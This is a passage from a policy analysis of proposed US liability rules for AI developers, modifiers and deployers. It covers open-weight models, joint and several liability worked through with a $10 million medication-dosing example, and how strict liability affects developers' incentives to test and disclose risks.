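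The bill covers any harm that occurs after it takes effect, even if the developer published the model years earlier. That helps victims, since old weights keep circulating. It also gives the developer a reason to issue warnings and corrected versions now, though it comes too late to make the original release any safer.

Under the bill, an open licence would protect the developer less than it does today. The bill would cancel contract terms that limit claims made under it, along with any promise by a deployer to reimburse the developer. A deployer that had compensated a patient could therefore argue that the developer owes it a share of the payment, despite the licence's "as is" clause.

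Under the bill, a hobbyist who fine-tunes a capable model has arguably developed a frontier model, and the bill has no exemption for volunteers, researchers or people who earn nothing from their work. Ramakrishnan's concern about making hobbyists strictly liable applies fully here. A hosting site could also be liable as a distributor, to the extent that its conduct was a cause of the harm.

### Dividing a $10 million loss

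Suppose the health version's wrong doses injure several patients, whose losses total $10 million. A court holds the company, the modifier and the deployer responsible, but the modifier is insolvent and pays nothing.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, and the patients lose the modifier's share. Under joint and several liability, which the Future of Life Institute chose for its product liability bill, the patients can collect the whole sum from any defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others. A court would set the shares based on each defendant's part in causing the harm and the defect, what it could know about the risks, and how close its actions were to the injury.

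The bill does not specify who pays a defendant's share if that defendant cannot. A court could require whichever defendant the patients sued to pay it, or divide it between the solvent defendants in proportion to their own shares. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| Shares of company, modifier and deployer | Several liability | Joint liability, missing share divided | Joint liability, company sued and left with the missing share |
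|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 70%, 20% | Company 1, deployer 2, patients lose 7 | Company 3.3, deployer 6.7 | Company 8, deployer 2 |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | Company 2, deployer 3, patients lose 5 | Company 4, deployer 6 | Company 7, deployer 3 |
| 60%, 10%, 30% | Company 6, deployer 3, patients lose 1 | Company 6.7, deployer 3.3 | Company 7, deployer 3 |

For example, if the company is 20 percent responsible, the deployer 30 percent and the insolvent defendant 50 percent, the company and the deployer split the $10 million in proportion to their own shares. The company pays $4 million and the deployer pays $6 million.

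The company might pay 10 percent of patients' losses if its original model gave safe doses and careless fine-tuning introduced the errors, or 60 percent if the original model made the same mistakes. If the company learned of the danger in the eighth month and told no one, a court could make it pay a larger share of the losses of patients injured after that.

Joint liability can make a company with a tenth of the responsibility pay 80 percent of the loss, or all of it if the deployer is insolvent too. Developers can fairly object that this makes them insure strangers they didn't choose. But the patients didn't choose the modifier either and could do little to protect themselves, whereas the company could expect some modifiers to be both careless and unable to pay. Dividing the unpaid share between the solvent defendants seems fairest, because the deployer picked the health version and earned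 money from it. It also keeps the result from depending on which defendant the patients sue.

A legislature could compromise by making defendants jointly liable only if they bear at least half of the responsibility. With shares of 20, 50 and 30 percent, neither solvent defendant reaches half, and the patients again lose $5 million. The compromise therefore doesn't protect patients when responsibility is spread across several parties, which is likely to be common with open models.

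The bill makes each party jointly liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. A court would probably read this phrase as a condition, so that any party whose conduct was a proximate cause is liable for the whole loss. Developers might also argue that the phrase limits each party's liability to its own share. But then no party would ever pay more than its share, and the right to claim money back from the other defendants would have no purpose.

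### The strict liability bill

None of these patients could use the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act). It applies when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The Act adds up deaths from one developer's models over twelve months, so 100 separate fatal doses in a year could qualify. But it covers only developers that have a frontier model and have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, so it excludes the company in the invented case.

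The bill classifies developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity. American law already puts blasting in this category, so a company that blasts rock must pay for the damage however careful it was. Victims of an AI catastrophe would not need to prove carelessness or a defect.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) argues that victims could not realistically prove either. This is less true when the weights are published, although the developer usually keeps its training data and its reasons for the release private.

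The comparison with blasting is imperfect. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* directs American courts to consider an activity's value to the community, as well as its risks, when deciding whether it is abnormally dangerous. The ARCH Act's findings cite a grave risk that reasonable care cannot remove and the small number of companies that profit, but they do not mention the value of the models, which is a large part of the case for publishing them.

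A separate clause makes a developer that publishes weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them within five years of release. It also covers models that others derive from those weights, so the developer could not avoid liability by showing that a criminal had removed the model's refusals.

The open-weight clause may impose less liability for publishing a model than for hosting one, because the Future of Life Institute's general rule for frontier models has no foreseeability test or five-year limit. If the clause replaces the general rule for published models, a developer can reduce its liability by publishing. If both rules apply, the clause's limits have no effect. The institute's summary of the rule includes both limits, so a court would probably enforce them. Victims of an attack in the sixth year would then have to rely on negligence or product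 liability, even though the copies would be just as dangerous as before.

The ARCH Act exempts deployers, hosting sites, users and universities, unless the same managers control them and the developer. Only frontier developers share the liability. If a small firm fine-tunes a published model badly and causes a catastrophe, the original developer pays and cannot recover anything from that firm under the Act. This protects small businesses much better than the product liability bill does. It also gives them less reason to be careful, although other laws still apply to them.

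### The federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could still adopt either of the Future of Life Institute's bills.

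The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original version on 23 July 2026, using part of a longer draft. The longer draft defines "material modification", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, so its drafters had at least considered changes to models.

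Two other proposals focus on liability for AI agents. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of a draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care.

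Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents that would impose criminal and civil liability on both developers and operators (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). An earlier Senate proposal, the *AI LEAD Act*, also covers both developers and deployers, in separate sections.

The sponsors and reporters mostly describe how these proposals would apply to companies that run their own models, so the last column of the table is an inference from how each proposal would work.

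| Proposal | Main method | Likely effect on published weights |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests, power to block release, liability for unintended actions | Strong before publication, weak afterwards |
| MONITOR Act | Licence before release | The regulator could refuse permission to publish |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent checks, power to block dangerous models | Could stop a dangerous release, but sets no standard in advance |
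| CLAIM Act (draft) | Liability for harm by agents, even without carelessness | Depends on whether a stranger's copy counts as the developer's agent |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Liability for failing to limit hacking abilities reasonably | Depends on whether a limit that strangers can remove is reasonable |

Supporters of open models fear that such rules could end open-weight release without formally banning it. In July, for example, Mike Masnick accused Anthropic on Techdirt of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. The same charge against the SAFE draft is partly justified. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft does not prohibit any form of release, and an ordinary open model could pass its tests. But nobody has written the regulator's standards yet, and if they required a developer to be able to halt its model after release, no open-weight model could meet them.

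The draft also includes an emergency power to stop dangerous models, which the sponsors emphasised in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). That power could not reach downloaded copies, so the regulator would have good reason to be stricter before release.

The draft's liability rule is less of a threat to open release. It applies to an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while doing an ordinary task. If a criminal tells a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the model is doing what its user intended, so the developer could argue that the rule does not apply.

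### Safer releases or fewer releases?

The Future of Life Institute expects strict liability to make developers improve their models before release rather than after a disaster. A developer that must pay for every catastrophe has a strong reason to test more, filter its training data or keep a dangerous model private, but it may also withhold useful models.

Suppose publishing a model would create $500 million in benefits and an expected $50 million in harm, and the developer would earn only $20 million of the benefits. Society would gain from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $30 million and so would not publish. With no liability, the same developer would publish even if the expected harm were $600 million. Under negligence law, a court can consider the $480 million that goes to other people, which is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for preferring it.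 Making blasters pay for all the harm they cause discourages useful work less, because their customers pay them for most of the benefits.

Supporters of the ARCH Act can reply that it covers only catastrophes and the largest models, so most open releases would be unaffected. That is a good answer when many models below the threshold are as capable as the one covered, but it does not help a hospital that wants to run the most capable model on its own computers.

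Liability also works poorly against developers abroad. Both model bills apply to any AI model accessible from the state, but a patient who wins a judgment against a foreign company with no American assets may collect nothing. If American companies stopped publishing their models, some users would turn to foreign models whose developers never expect to pay damages.

Under the product liability bill, an American deployer that built its app on a foreign model would owe patients the full $10 million if the developer and the modifier could not pay. Deployers would therefore have reason to test foreign models carefully, or to choose developers that can pay their share. The ARCH Act, by contrast, exempts deployers, so victims of a catastrophe caused by a foreign model might have no defendant able to pay.

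Liability also gives a developer too little financial reason to prevent losses larger than its assets, because it cannot pay more than it has. If a developer with $2 billion in assets publishes a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of harm, the expected harm is $200 million, and it would be worth spending up to that amount to remove the danger. But the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

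Neither model bill requires developers to buy insurance or creates a compensation fund. The omission is surprising in the ARCH Act, because the institute argues that a single failure could cause more harm than any insurer can absorb. If that is true, few developers could absorb it either. Compulsory insurance would cover part of the loss and give insurers a reason to inspect models before release, though insurers would struggle to price coverage for copies whose use nobody can observe. A fund paid for by all frontier developers would compensate victims more reliably, but careful developers would subsidise careless ones.

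### Would developers stop looking for risks?

Ramakrishnan objects that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. This objection is most serious under rules that base liability on what the developer knew. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, a developer that tests how easily people can turn its model into a weapon may create proof that it foresaw the alteration, and so lose its best defence.

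The bill reduces this problem by also counting what the developer should have known, treating inadequate testing as evidence of a defect, and letting a court draw conclusions from missing records. A developer that chose not to test would therefore take a considerable risk. But the "should have known" standard works well only for dangers that other developers already look for. A developer that invents a new test and finds an unfamiliar danger may still be worse off in court than one that never thought of the test.

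Pure strict liability removes more of the incentive to stay ignorant. If a developer must pay for a catastrophe whether or not it knew of the danger, it gains from finding the danger early and preventing the harm. The ARCH Act applies this rule to hosted models, but its open-weight clause covers only foreseeable harm. This restores some of the incentive to stay ignorant about open-weight models, which are the hardest to correct after release.

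Strict liability does much less to encourage disclosure. A developer that discovers its model helped cause an injury may be the only party that knows, and telling the victims would expose it to a lawsuit. In the medication case, a company that privately compares the two versions and finds the same fault in both could publish a corrected model without disclosing the fault and hope that no patient links an injury to it.

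Outside investigators have no such reason to keep quiet. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, and the SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside the companies. Either the auditors or the evaluators could find a danger that a developer would prefer not to know about. But auditors protect patients only if they can report their findings to someone other than the developer, and the company in the invented case is probably too small to have auditors.
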